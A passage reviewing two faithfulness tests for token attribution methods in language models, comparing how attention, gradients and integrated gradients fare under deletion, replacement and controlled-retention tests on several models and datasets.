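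*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares the tokens an attribution method ranks highest with randomly chosen ones. The test keeps the top 20% of tokens and either deletes the rest or replaces them with tokens from other texts. It then counts how often the top tokens preserve the prediction better than each of 50 random sets of the same size. A method with no useful information should beat a random set about half the time.

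The tests covered attention weights and gradients on seven models and four English datasets, for 56 combinations in total. When words were deleted, 18 combinations won less than half of their comparisons. Most of these used gradients, which often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. Replacing words instead of deleting them also changed the results a great deal. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention weights for Llama-3.2 won 86.4% of comparisons with deletion but 42.6% with replacement tokens. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate.

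Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating disagreement as uncertainty. This is sensible, but their replacement texts aren't natural either. One of their examples turns a film review into "gorgeous a seductive an". The two tests could therefore agree because both are misleading in the same way. Another option is to fine-tune the model on altered texts, but they point out that the test then applies to a different model from the one people use.

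Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, addressed a different flaw: an earlier test kept more of the text for methods with higher average scores. The test kept each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score and set it to zero otherwise. On IMDB with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and IG kept 18, and the random scores preserved the output better (0.132 against 0.089).

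Huang and Chan raise every score to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of tokens. They then average the results over shares from 5% to 95%. On Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, IG and gradient times input now preserve the output better than random scores do, and by similar amounts. In the opposite test, which removes high-scored tokens, on one of the two models IG only matched random scores. The test makes comparisons fairer, but it still replaces embeddings with zeros, so the text remains unnatural, as Huang and Chan acknowledge.

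Neither reply settles how IG would do on natural text. Basu and Chakraborty left IG out of their tests on models with 7 billion or more parameters because it needed too much memory. They call its BERT results strong, but of the four methods they tested on BERT, it came second on SST-2 and last on IMDB.
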